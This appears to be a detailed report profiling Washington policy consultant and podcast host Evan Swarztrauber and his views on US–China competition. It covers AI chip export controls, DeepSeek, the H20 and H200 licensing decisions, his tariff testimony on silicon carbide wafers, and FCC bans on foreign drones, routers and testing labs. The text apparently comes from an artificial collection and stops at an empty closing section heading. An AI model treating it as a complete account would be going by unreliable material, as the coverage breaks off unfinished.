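# Evan Swarztrauber on US–China AI competition and technology policy

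## Who Evan Swarztrauber is and where he sets out his views

Evan Swarztrauber is a technology-policy consultant and podcast host in Washington, D.C. He formerly advised two members of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that regulates broadcast, telephone and satellite networks and decides which wireless devices may go on sale. On *The Center Edge*, the podcast he launched in May 2026, he says he has spent more than a decade on policy debates that include AI, antitrust, broadband, privacy, trade and competition between the United States and China.

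Swarztrauber has testified in favor of higher tariffs on Chinese semiconductor materials, and he has interviewed officials, investors and researchers about AI regulation, rare-earth minerals and Chinese-made equipment. Most of the material under his name consists of such interviews, in which other people do much of the talking, so it contains much less of his own opinion than the number of episodes would suggest.

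### Career

Swarztrauber studied at George Washington University, worked on political campaigns in New York City and was a communications staffer in the New York State Assembly. He then became director of public affairs at TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, where he co-founded the *Tech Policy Podcast* and hosted it from its launch in January 2016. According to the Benton Institute's *Commissioner Carr Statement on New Staff Appointment*, he worked there on media ownership, video competition and the broadcast incentive auction, in which the FCC bought frequencies back from television stations and resold them to wireless carriers.

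That undated notice concerned his move to the office of Brendan Carr, then an FCC commissioner, as policy adviser for media issues. He had probably arrived by February 2019. The trade news site Wireless Estimator reported in *Swarztrauber, FCC Chairman Pai's new policy advisor, is well-versed on towers* (2019) that he attended a convention of wireless tower builders that month with Carr and the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai. Carr credited him with work on media rules, cable franchising, wireless infrastructure and workforce training.

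On September 30, 2019, Swarztrauber moved to Pai's office as policy adviser, succeeding Nathan Leamer. In *Swarztrauber Takes Over as Pai Policy Adviser*, trade reporter John Eggerton quoted an email in which Swarztrauber praised Carr for reforms that "helped secure U.S. leadership in 5G". He was already treating a telecommunications issue as a matter of national standing, though he did not mention China.

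After the FCC, he was a senior vice president at AxAdvocacy, a public affairs agency, and then a senior fellow on broadband and telecom policy at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a Washington think tank. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Evan Swarztrauber* (2025) lists these posts without dates. At FAI he hosted *The Dynamist*, a podcast on technology and government, for what he later called "the past few years". In January 2025, while still at FAI, he founded CorePoint Strategies, a technology and telecommunications policy consulting firm.

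His newest affiliation is with the Digital Progress Institute (DPI), where he is a senior fellow. DPI is a non-profit that sponsors *The Center Edge* and promotes bipartisan, incremental changes in technology and telecom policy. Nick Degani co-founded it in 2021 after almost fourteen years at the FCC, including four as senior counsel to Pai, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Nicholas Degani*. Its president, Joel Thayer, once clerked for Pai. Thayer is also a senior fellow for AI at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, according to the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Joel Thayer*.

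In May 2026 Swarztrauber gave his current posts as principal of CorePoint and senior fellow at DPI. It is unclear whether he still has a formal tie to FAI. The think tank's April 2025 profile lists him as a senior fellow and host of *The Dynamist*, but he no longer hosts that podcast. His Daily Signal author page, *Evan Swarztrauber*, lists him as a "non-resident" senior fellow at FAI. When he introduced his new podcast, he mentioned FAI only as the former home of *The Dynamist*.

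### Chips, export controls and preemption

The debates he covers concern how companies build AI and which government may regulate it. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, which developers adjust in many steps by running huge amounts of text and other data through it. Each step is mostly multiplication of large grids of numbers. Specialised chips can do many of these multiplications at once, so developers link thousands of them in data centres and run them for weeks or months. Running the finished model for users also takes chips. People in the field call this computing power "compute". A country short of advanced chips can train fewer large models and serve fewer users, although more efficient methods can make up part of the shortfall.

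Chips are one input among several. Andrew Lohn (2026), who leads a research team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told a congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that competition with China is intense in finance, semiconductors and the models themselves. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Beijing is working on every layer at once, from chips and computing infrastructure to models and applications. He added that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at "artificial general intelligence", roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work. If Chan is right, the common view that the two countries are racing toward the same goal is too simple.

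Swarztrauber's main signed statement on China is about tariffs rather than export controls. A tariff is a tax on imports. It protects American producers from cheap foreign goods but does nothing directly to keep American chips out of Chinese data centres. An export control requires a seller to obtain a government licence before shipping certain goods to certain countries or buyers. Officials can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. The Department of Commerce runs the export controls on AI chips, which are meant to limit the compute available to Chinese developers and the Chinese military.

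In the United States, both Congress and state legislatures can make laws on AI. States are largely free to act where Congress has not. California, for instance, passed SB 53 in 2025, which requires developers of the most powerful models to publish how they assess risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. But under what lawyers call preemption, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all.

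A federal ban on such laws would have blocked much of this activity. The House passed an early version of a moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill, and the Senate removed it in July. On November 20 congressional Republicans tried again through the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025).

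### Signed writing and testimony

The fullest statement on China under Swarztrauber's name is *Section 301 Investigation on China's Acts, Policies, and Practices* (2025), his testimony to the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which handles trade disputes. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the USTR respond to foreign practices that are unreasonable or discriminatory and that burden or restrict American commerce. In December 2024, the agency opened an inquiry into whether China's conduct in semiconductors met that test.

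FAI posted the text under the date March 18, 2025, and it opens with "Today, I testified." The official transcript, USTR's *Section 301 Investigation* (2025), dates the hearing to March 11. March 18 was the deadline for follow-up comments, which may explain the discrepancy.

His subject was silicon carbide wafers, thin discs of a material that withstands high power and harsh conditions. Manufacturers use them in electric vehicles, power grids, radar and missile defence. They are not the processors that train AI models. Swarztrauber argued that Beijing subsidises its wafer makers so that they can sell below cost, drive American and allied producers out of business and leave the United States dependent on Chinese supply. He compared this with what had happened in solar panels, LED screens and lithium-ion batteries.

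He asked for a tariff on the wafers and finished products containing them, well above the 20 percent that then applied to Chinese goods generally. He also wanted the agency to investigate Chinese firms that use third countries to hide their ownership, and the government to favour domestic wafers in its purchasing, above all for the military. He mentioned AI once, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a "potential example" of sanctions evasion but cautioning that more facts were still to come.

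A Treasury official then asked what evidence he had that Chinese practices were burdening American commerce in industries such as telecommunications. Swarztrauber pointed to a fall in the price of a wafer from $1,500 to $500, a surge in Chinese patents (which he did not think "nefarious on its face") and China's growing market share. He called the evidence circumstantial and offered to send specifics later. Jeff Ferry, another witness on his panel, supported him on prices, citing an estimate that the price of one common size of wafer had fallen 60 percent in a year. Ferry also said that Wolfspeed, the leading American maker, was laying off a tenth of its staff.

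Other witnesses disputed the wider case. Wenjia Cao, for a Chinese trade chamber, said there was little sign of injury to American firms, whose share of global semiconductor revenue had risen from 46 percent in 2018 to 50.2 percent in 2023. Ed Brzytwa of the Consumer Technology Association, a US industry group, warned that tariffs would raise the price of technology for American buyers. Cao's figure covers the whole industry, so it does not refute a complaint about a single material. Still, Swarztrauber had much stronger evidence of collapsing prices than of Beijing's purpose in causing them, for which he relied mainly on the comparison with solar panels and batteries.

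His other signed work from this period is mostly about different subjects.

| Title | Outlet and date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| *Section 301 Investigation on China's Acts, Policies, and Practices* | FAI; delivered March 11, 2025 | Chinese subsidies for silicon carbide wafers, with one sentence on DeepSeek |
| *On the Internet, No One Knows You're a Dog* | FAI; February 18, 2025 | Checking users' ages online while protecting their privacy |
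| *Coalition Letter in Support of Gail Slater's Nomination* | FAI; February 10, 2025 | A joint letter on a federal appointment |
| *Eliminating Regulatory Burdens at the FCC* | FAI; undated | Cutting FCC rules |
| *The $100 Billion Question Nobody's Asking*, with Luke Hogg | The Daily Signal; undated | Federal spending on information technology |

Neither FAI nor The Daily Signal lists a signed article by Swarztrauber devoted to AI, chip export controls or preemption, so this report relies mostly on his recorded remarks for his views on those subjects.

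### The podcasts as evidence

The testimony is the strongest evidence of his views. He prepared the text, delivered it under his own name and took a question on it from a government official. The spoken and written versions differ slightly. The important difference is that at the hearing he said Chinese conduct "burdens U.S. commerce", which is part of the legal test but is missing from the corresponding sentence of the written text.

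Swarztrauber's statements on air are also good evidence of his views. His questions as a host are less reliable, since interviewers routinely put arguments they do not share in order to draw out a guest. The introductory episode of *The Center Edge* is unusually useful because he has no guest and speaks for himself throughout. In it he mocks Washington habits, including the claim that China wins whenever the speaker does not get their way. The series had two episodes when it launched in May 2026.

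Transcripts also contain errors. In the transcript of that introduction, Swarztrauber promises interviews with regulators who hold "real lovers of power", where the episode notes have "levers". The stenographer at the trade hearing garbled his description of FAI as a think tank. These errors are easy to spot, but a dropped "not" would be much harder to catch, so the written text or the audio is more reliable for a disputed phrase.

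The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Dynamist* is the larger archive, but it is easier to misread. Its episode descriptions are unsigned and refer to the host in the third person ("Evan is joined by"). Some contain opinions. The notes for the December 23, 2025 episode, a review of the year, include the claim that some of the Trump administration's measures "appeared to let our chief adversary off the hook", meaning China. Swarztrauber may have written that sentence or agreed with it, but so might a colleague, so it is weak evidence of his view.

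In other episodes, the opinions are clearly the guests' own. In October 2025, Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that governments should regulate the misuse of AI but not its development. The notes for a November episode on preemption with Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, end with questions about whether Congress could agree on a national standard and don't include the host's answer. Other people did the interviewing in at least one episode, a live one on October 14, 2025. Josh Levine of FAI led a panel of space companies, and Nathan Leamer, whom Swarztrauber had replaced in Pai's office six years earlier, questioned Carr.

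### Interests he has disclosed

Swarztrauber founded CorePoint, which sells advice on technology and telecommunications policy, the field he also covers as a podcast host. He disclosed the firm in the first episode of his new podcast, and FAI's profile of him had mentioned it a year earlier. At the trade hearing, two months after founding CorePoint, he introduced himself only as a senior fellow at FAI. Neither the profile nor the podcast's notes name CorePoint's clients, so they don't show whether any client has a stake in chips, tariffs or AI rules, and the firm's existence isn't evidence that one does.

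Swarztrauber is a fellow at DPI, which sponsors *The Center Edge*, and in the introduction he thanked his colleagues Thayer and Degani for the support that had made the show possible. On the first full episode, he interviewed Carr, by then chairman of the FCC, about a security programme aimed at Chinese-made drones and Wi-Fi routers. He told listeners that Carr was "my old boss" when announcing the interview, and the episode notes include his work for Carr during the first Trump administration.

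## Chip export controls and the lessons of DeepSeek

Swarztrauber was hosting discussions of chip export controls by October 2023. Washington has since tightened the controls, banned another chip, and later agreed to license a more powerful one. The published notes for his episodes list guests and questions but not his own answers. His clearest remark on the subject is the sentence about DeepSeek in his trade testimony.

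### How a chip control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, first sets a performance limit above which chips need a licence for sale to China. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), the rules that took full effect in October 2023 set the limit at roughly the level of the H100, a chip from Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI processors.

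Chinese developers who cannot buy such chips have to use older or weaker ones. These can do the same calculations, but more chips and more electricity are needed. They also tend to exchange data more slowly, which matters because developers split a large model across thousands of chips that share results at every step of training. Before October 2023, Nvidia could sell China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, and DeepSeek used H800s.

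The resulting shortage of compute should slow Chinese developers as a group, though a determined laboratory may still build one excellent model. In its post, FAI accepted this and described the aim as limiting China's total training capacity rather than stopping individual projects. FAI also expected the effect to grow. A new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and ship, and with each generation a fixed limit falls further behind the best American hardware, while Chinese firms' stockpiled chips become outdated.

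### Ways around the controls

Shortly after the Biden administration tightened chip export controls, Swarztrauber interviewed two researchers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which works on reducing the risks of advanced AI. The notes for The Dynamist's *Chip Wars, China, & Compute Governance w/ Onni Aarne & Erich Grunewald* (2023), dated October 31, list three questions: whether China could smuggle the chips, whether the rules would push it to develop more of its own, and whether it could get the computing power it needed through "the cloud." Grunewald had written a report on smuggling. The notes don't include the guests' answers or Swarztrauber's views, but all three questions remain open.

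Smugglers typically buy chips in a country where the sale is legal and then send them on. Catching them depends on inspectors, but FAI called BIS "notoriously under-resourced" and said it enforces its rules with a giant spreadsheet. FAI proposed a whistleblower programme and technology to verify where chips are.

It is simpler for a Chinese company to rent restricted chips in a data centre abroad. Because the hardware never enters China, no export to China takes place. FAI linked this practice to a jump in H100 shipments to Singapore, which accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's projected revenue. That figure is based on where sales went and doesn't identify who used the chips. The Remote Access Security Act, which would have let the Commerce Department apply its controls to cloud companies, passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. Congress was discussing limits on cloud access again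 in January 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

Chinese-made chips are a slower way around the export controls. The start-up Zhipu AI has released a model trained on them, but Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* puts expected output at Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips, at only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year. Chinese manufacturers still depend on foreign firms for advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and have to make AI chips with older tools and an inefficient process. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, made a similar case in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, disputing a claim by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking.

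Developers can also get more out of the chips they have. DeepSeek turned that possibility into a political argument.

### What DeepSeek showed

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 for $5.6 million, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). On January 20, 2025, it released R1, a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. A week later its iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Shares in Nvidia and other technology companies fell sharply.

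Swarztrauber released an episode the next day with Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and Sam Hammond, FAI's senior economist. The notes for The Dynamist's *DeepSeek* (2025) include a caution to be sceptical of news from China, but describe R1 as a challenge to the belief that massive computing power and investment would keep the United States ahead. They also include a question for the guests: if Chinese companies can innovate despite the restrictions, "should the U.S. rethink its approach?" The notes are unsigned, and a host who supported or opposed the restrictions could ask that question.

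The same notes list R1's cost as $6 million, compared with the hundreds of millions that OpenAI spent on o1, its nearest competitor. RAND gives almost the same figure for the December model. The notes may therefore be combining the cost of one DeepSeek model with the performance of another, which would exaggerate how cheaply the company had caught up.

Within days, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because scarcity had taught its engineers to use limited computing resources more efficiently. On this view, American companies lose sales and the country gains little. FAI's post, published a day later without a named author, drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that compute had become more valuable because each chip now achieved more. It compared this to Henry Ford finding a way to drive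 ten times farther on the same petrol, which would make oil reserves worth more.

A developer's capability depends roughly on the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. FAI cited estimates that better methods have the same effect as doubling computing power every 5 to 14 months. At those rates, after a year a given number of chips would do the work of 1.8 to 5.3 times as many. But efficient methods spread, and if American and Chinese developers both adopt them, a country with ten times the hardware keeps its tenfold advantage.

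The advantage matters less when a task requires only a certain level of ability. More efficient training lets developers with modest supplies of chips build models good enough to write software or analyse satellite images, for instance, and those models remain useful even if an American company has a better one. Brookings has the better argument if the controls are meant to deny China particular abilities, while FAI does if they are meant to keep a lead in the most advanced systems and in the number of people who can use them.

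DeepSeek was also a poor test of the 2023 rules because it used chips that those rules did not yet cover. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." FAI treated his statement as close to proof that the controls worked. The statement is good evidence that the controls were painful, but a company can be short of chips and still improve quickly. FAI granted that the shortage had forced DeepSeek's team to find new tricks, but replied that no one would advise Meta or OpenAI to give up 90 percent of their computing resources to become more inventive.

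Distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, complicates both readings. The model learns to imitate answers that would have been expensive to discover independently. May (2025), in *Beyond Export Controls*, described DeepSeek's strategy as a combination of compliant hardware, distillation from earlier language models and reuse of open research. Chip controls do not stop a developer from collecting another model's answers. But if part of DeepSeek's ability came from stronger models, its training bill leaves out much of what that ability cost to create, and the method works only after someone else has built the stronger model.

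The gap between the two countries also depends on which models one counts. In August 2025 Swarztrauber interviewed Charles Clancy, chief technology officer of MITRE, which links government needs with technical research. Clancy's team had found that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, outperformed American ones on key benchmarks, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's notes. The finding did not cover the closed models that companies such as OpenAI keep on their own servers. By 2026 Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, was discussing the rivalry in a Council on Foreign Relations interview titled *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*.

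Swarztrauber's own comment on DeepSeek, in his March 2025 testimony, was about possible sanctions evasion, and it differs from both January readings. If DeepSeek had obtained chips illegally, its success would be stronger evidence about enforcement than about whether limits on compute can work. The remark suggests he regarded evasion as a problem worth the government's attention, although someone who thought the rules were badly designed could have said the same. He offered no evidence of evasion at the hearing, and Nvidia had been free to sell H800s like DeepSeek's to China.

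### From the H20 to the H200

In a January 2025 post, FAI had also urged the government to restrict the H20. Nvidia designed that chip in response to the export controls, as the researcher Lennart Heim explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*. The Trump administration banned its sale to China in April, then reversed the ban in August on condition that Nvidia hand over 15 percent of the revenue.

That month the government also agreed to buy a stake in Intel, the only major American company that manufactures its own advanced chips. President Trump had called for its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his investments in Chinese companies, but he praised Tan a few weeks later when announcing the deal. The price was $8.9 billion for 9.9 percent of the company, according to CSIS's *U.S. Takes 10% Stake in Intel and Nvidia Halts H20 Production*. The money came from outstanding grants under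 the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises domestic chipmaking.

Swarztrauber discussed both deals on September 16 with Oren Cass, founder of the think tank American Compass. Cass supported the CHIPS Act and, according to the episode notes, had been "highly critical" of letting Nvidia export more chips to China. The notes present the dispute as a balance between exporting American technology and protecting trade secrets and an advantage in AI, and they attribute the criticism only to Cass. A day later FAI published *Trump’s Misguided Chips Deal With China* (2025), which put the American share of the world's AI supercomputing resources at nearly 75 percent but called the lead tenuous because most of the capacity needed for the 2030s did not yet exist. FAI's position was clear by then, but its commentary should not be attributed to Swarztrauber just because he hosted its podcast.

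On December 8 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell a better chip, the H200, to customers in China, with 25 percent going to the US government. Swarztrauber's year-in-review episode with his FAI colleagues Luke Hogg and Josh Levine appeared fifteen days later. Its unsigned notes refer to measures that seemed to let China "off the hook". The H200 decision is an obvious candidate because of the timing, but the notes don't name the measures, and a few lines earlier they mention Trump's repeated reprieves for TikTok. The sentence therefore wouldn't establish what Swarztrauber thought of the H200 decision, even if he wrote it.

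BIS put the new policy into a rule on January 13, 2026. Officials had previously reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning they would normally refuse, but they now decide case by case, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains. Applicants must show that the sale will not reduce the supply available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own users, and that an independent US laboratory has tested the chips. A presidential proclamation imposed a 25 percent tariff on advanced chips imported for customers outside the country, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Chips that pass through the United States for testing on their way to China can therefore incur the tariff.

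Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell. These figures come from records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November, reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent, counting their subsidiaries, received approval for 150,000 each. Some approvals went to firms that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, including Tencent and Alibaba. The total was larger than the one year's output that Perry World House reported for Huawei's newest chips.

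Far fewer H200s reached China than the US had approved. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing also required import licences. When ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, most of the chips that the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Chinese companies can still use chips they own in foreign data centres, so counting only deliveries to China understates the compute that the US licences make available to them.

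Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The company left such sales out of its forecast, although US policy permitted them as of late November 2026. Two days after Nvidia's announcement, Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, relayed a report by The Information that Kessler had pushed his staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over the objections of other agencies.

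### The dispute over selling chips to China

Supporters of controls argue that advanced chips are the input China most lacks, so selling them closes China's most important gap with the United States. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called the policy a "strategic speed bump" in *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), and supporters don't promise a complete blockade. Chips are also scarce in the United States. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that some analysts worry American customers may get fewer chips if Nvidia uses its limited manufacturing capacity to fill Chinese orders. The January rule addresses this concern directly, but it relies on what the applicant can show about future supply.

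Opponents reply that lost sales weaken the American companies on which the lead depends. Neil Chilson made this argument in May 2026 against the AI Overwatch Act, a bill to restrict exports of high-end chips. Sobolik, in *We Should Starve Adversaries AI Compute*, answered that controls did not seem to be doing Nvidia material harm, and quoted Huang's boast that demand for computing was "growing exponentially". That answer is strong while Nvidia can sell everything it makes, but it would weaken if demand elsewhere fell.

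The more serious objection is that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market and gives their customers a reason to put up with inferior products until they improve. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that this would ultimately weaken American leadership in AI, and that the United States would do better to remain the supplier of choice. Some supporters of sales go further and hope to keep Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, since switching would require them to rewrite software and retrain staff.

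Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* disputes that hope, and Beijing's conduct in 2026 supports the sceptics. When offered the H200, the Chinese government rationed imports, and domestic chips continued to gain ground. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* also notes that China was pursuing self-reliance before Washington relaxed its rules. But critics of controls can fairly point to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, which says the Biden-era controls "turbocharged" that drive, though it also doubts that sales can now keep China dependent. These claims can both be true, since controls may have sped up the growth of a Chinese industry that relaxing them will not reverse. If so, the remaining question is how much it is worth to keep compute scarce in China for a few more years.

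On one point, Swarztrauber's testimony is closer to the case for export controls. He said the Chinese government subsidises its own suppliers until foreign competitors fail. Such a government would be unlikely to stay dependent on Nvidia just because Washington let it buy the company's chips. But he was asking for a US tariff on imported wafers, and he didn't tell the hearing whether Nvidia should be licensed to sell processors to China, or on what terms.

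## Chinese-made equipment, apps and supply chains as security risks

The FCC's device rules limit which foreign products Americans can buy, whereas export controls limit what American companies can sell to China. Swarztrauber discussed the device rules with Brendan Carr on May 18, 2026, in The Center Edge's *FCC Chair Brendan Carr on Drone Dominance, Wireless Security*. He introduced most topics at length before asking about them, so the transcript contains far more of his own words than the notes to his older episodes do.

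### How the covered list works

Almost every device that sends a wireless signal needs the FCC's authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell it in the United States. The covered list names equipment that the FCC must refuse to authorise because security officials consider it too dangerous.

Under a 2019 law, the FCC must list equipment once national security authorities find that it poses an unacceptable risk. The agency cannot add anything to the list on its own, as the FCC (2026) explained in a fact sheet on Wi-Fi routers. A group of agencies convened by the White House delivered its finding on routers on March 20, 2026, and the FCC updated the list three days later.

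Once a product is listed, the FCC refuses to authorise new models. Owners can keep using their devices, and shops can still import and sell previously approved models. Swarztrauber assured drone owners that they would not go to "FCC jail". Carr was less exact when he said that listing a product "effectively prohibits it from being used in the U.S.", and only later explained that people could continue to use existing models.

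The restrictions can still affect older models, however. Manufacturers normally cannot change a listed device, even by updating its software, so it could stop receiving security fixes. In January 2026 the FCC waived this rule for drone updates that protect consumers, according to *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup*, from the law firm Wiley. Carr also said the FCC could sometimes "reach back" to existing models. In June it barred imports and marketing of previously authorised equipment that had been added to the list by 2024, according to BACL's *Recent 2026 Covered List Changes* (2026). That measure does not apply to the drone and router entries, which were added later.

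Removing equipment already in use is expensive. Joel Thayer, the president of Swarztrauber's sponsor, described an earlier attempt in an undated article, *Congress Has a Chance to Rid Our Networks of Huawei*. Congress had ordered American carriers to replace equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, but at the time had provided only 39.5 percent of the money needed. At least 24,000 pieces of Chinese equipment remained in the networks.

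As a last step, a manufacturer can ask the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security for an exception called a "conditional approval", which makes its product eligible for authorisation again. Applicants must disclose their foreign owners and their supply chain and submit a plan for manufacturing in the United States, according to Steptoe's *The FCC's Covered List*.

The first entries, in March 2021, named five Chinese companies. Newer entries cover whole categories of goods based on where they are produced, "regardless of nationality of the producer", in the words of the FCC (2026) notice on routers. Production includes design and development as well as assembly. A router from an allied country therefore needs an exception, just as a Chinese one does. The security finding also quotes President Trump's national security strategy, which says the United States must never depend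 on an outside power for core components. This argument for domestic production would apply even if no foreign manufacturer had ever spied on anyone.

### Drones

The FCC added foreign-made drones and their critical components to the list on December 22, 2025. Swarztrauber had discussed the subject two years earlier with Lars Schönander of FAI in the podcast episode "TikTok with Wings?". The episode's unsigned notes, collected in mypodcastdata's *Explorez tous les épisodes de The Dynamist*, put Chinese manufacturer DJI's global market share at 70 percent. They describe the company as close to China's military and able to disable its drones remotely, but also raise the possibility that the alarm was another "red scare".

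Swarztrauber asked Carr what the government feared, and suggested a Chinese spy drone hidden among news crews' drones at a large public event. Carr replied that nobody wanted "a Huawei on wings", meaning a device that gathers intelligence and sends it to a foreign adversary. He also mentioned drone swarms and attacks on mass gatherings. An attacker can use a drone made in any country, including the United States, so the ban on foreign models does more to counter espionage than terrorism.

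Swarztrauber then put the manufacturers' objections to him. DJI was suing the FCC. Autel, another Chinese company, said that its drones stored flight data locally by default, that no adversary government had ever asked it for data, and that it would refuse if one did. Some companies complained that they could not contest findings based on classified evidence.

Carr's answer was mostly about procedure. He said the FCC would not compromise on security but had limited the economic damage by starting with new models. He also said that its decisions needed a supporting record, that companies could appeal, and that judges would see any classified portions of the record. Judicial review is a check on the government, but a company cannot rebut evidence that only the judge has read. Carr did not address Autel's claims about its data.

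Swarztrauber gave a better reply later in the interview, on a different topic. He called it "obvious" that outsiders struggle to tell whether a Chinese entity is working with the government, and added that any entity could be at any time because of China's national security law. He did not apply this point to Autel, but if he is right, the company's clean record does little to rule out future cooperation, since Beijing could make its first demand tomorrow. His point does not justify banning drones from Germany or Japan, which the list also covers.

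He was more willing to give opinions on production. Citing the war in Ukraine, he said cheap drones let a weaker power frustrate a stronger one. He also said China had long been "flooding the market" with them, much the same complaint he had made about silicon carbide wafers in his trade testimony. He said people who wanted to keep buying new DJI models could "gripe all they want", but the decision had been made. He sounds impatient with the objectors there, though he may only have been moving the conversation along.

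Carr planned to let American manufacturers experiment faster. A company could wait six to nine months for permission to test a jamming device and another six to nine months for time at a federal test range. The FCC was considering "innovation zones" in remote areas where engineers could try many frequencies with little risk to aircraft or emergency calls.

The ban has since narrowed. By August, according to an FCC (2026) notice, the government had exempted toy drones and, until January 2028, drones that met its "Buy American" standard or were on a Pentagon list of cleared models.

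### Routers

Swarztrauber said that the United States had no significant production of routers, which connect the devices in a home to the internet. Speaking for puzzled people in the industry, he asked how a ban on every foreign-made router could work when there were no American ones to buy instead. Two months later, *There isn't a single consumer Wi-Fi router that is 100% American-made* (Hively, 2026) supported his premise.

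Carr blamed a "hollowing out" of American industry and said exceptions would solve the problem. The government would ban everything first, then decide on exceptions case by case, considering what American factories could make and how long it would take to move production.

Swarztrauber then asked whether officials favoured companies that manufactured in friendly countries or those that made binding promises to build in the United States. He called this discretion "a tremendous amount of power" for an agency to hold. Carr said that the decision belonged to the two security departments, and gave examples of easy cases, such as a software update or a replacement screw from another country. He did not say how the departments would treat a Taiwanese router with no plans for an American factory. Steptoe's account of the application suggests that promises of domestic production are a factor, since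 every applicant must submit a plan.

The exceptions soon covered many large brands. Netgear, Adtran and Amazon's eero received approvals in April, according to CAICT's *FCC updates "conditional approval" for two batches of routers and drones*. Zyxel and EnGenius followed (Telecompaper, *FCC awards conditional exemptions to Zyxel and EnGenius consumer routers*). Nokia's approval runs to October 2027, according to another FCC notice (2026). In September, Taiwan's Asus won permission to introduce new foreign-made models until March 2028 (Oberoi, 2026, *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers*).

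TP-Link, a brand that began in China and may be the largest supplier of routers to American homes, still could not sell its latest models in the US in November, according to Slashdot's *Trump Admin Still Won't Let TP-Link Sell Routers In US* (2026). A ban on all foreign routers had become a licensing system that let in many non-Chinese brands but kept out the best-known brand with Chinese roots. This outcome suggests a concern about China more than the rule's wording does, since the rule covers all foreign routers.

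The security benefit will also arrive slowly. The government justified the listing by citing cyberattacks such as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, in which hackers exploited routers that Americans were already using. Those routers remain in place, and shops can still sell the same models.

### Testing laboratories and online listings

Before the FCC authorises a device, a laboratory tests it, mainly to check that it uses the right frequencies at the right power. Swarztrauber said it "kind of blew my mind" that 75 percent of these laboratories had been in China. Carr said that about 75 percent of all electronics were tested there. These are different claims, because a few big laboratories could test most of the devices. Neither man gave a source.

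When Swarztrauber asked whether a specific event had prompted the FCC to act, Carr named none. He said the laboratories' job had changed because they now had to check that a new gadget was not a banned Huawei or DJI product under another label. The FCC was therefore removing laboratories with ties to the Chinese military and others it considered untrustworthy. This is a stronger case than the one for routers, since a laboratory under Beijing's influence would be checking for products that Beijing's companies want to sell. But Carr also made arguments about trade. He appealed to reciprocity, saying that China would never accept an American laboratory's word, and said he wanted to bring testing work home.

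Listed products also remained easy to find on Amazon, eBay and smaller sites. Swarztrauber pointed out that the FCC does not regulate online marketplaces, and that the sites had a reason to resist because they take a cut of each sale. Carr said that every company the FCC contacted had agreed to new checks, and that millions of listings had disappeared.

### TikTok and the "new Cold War"

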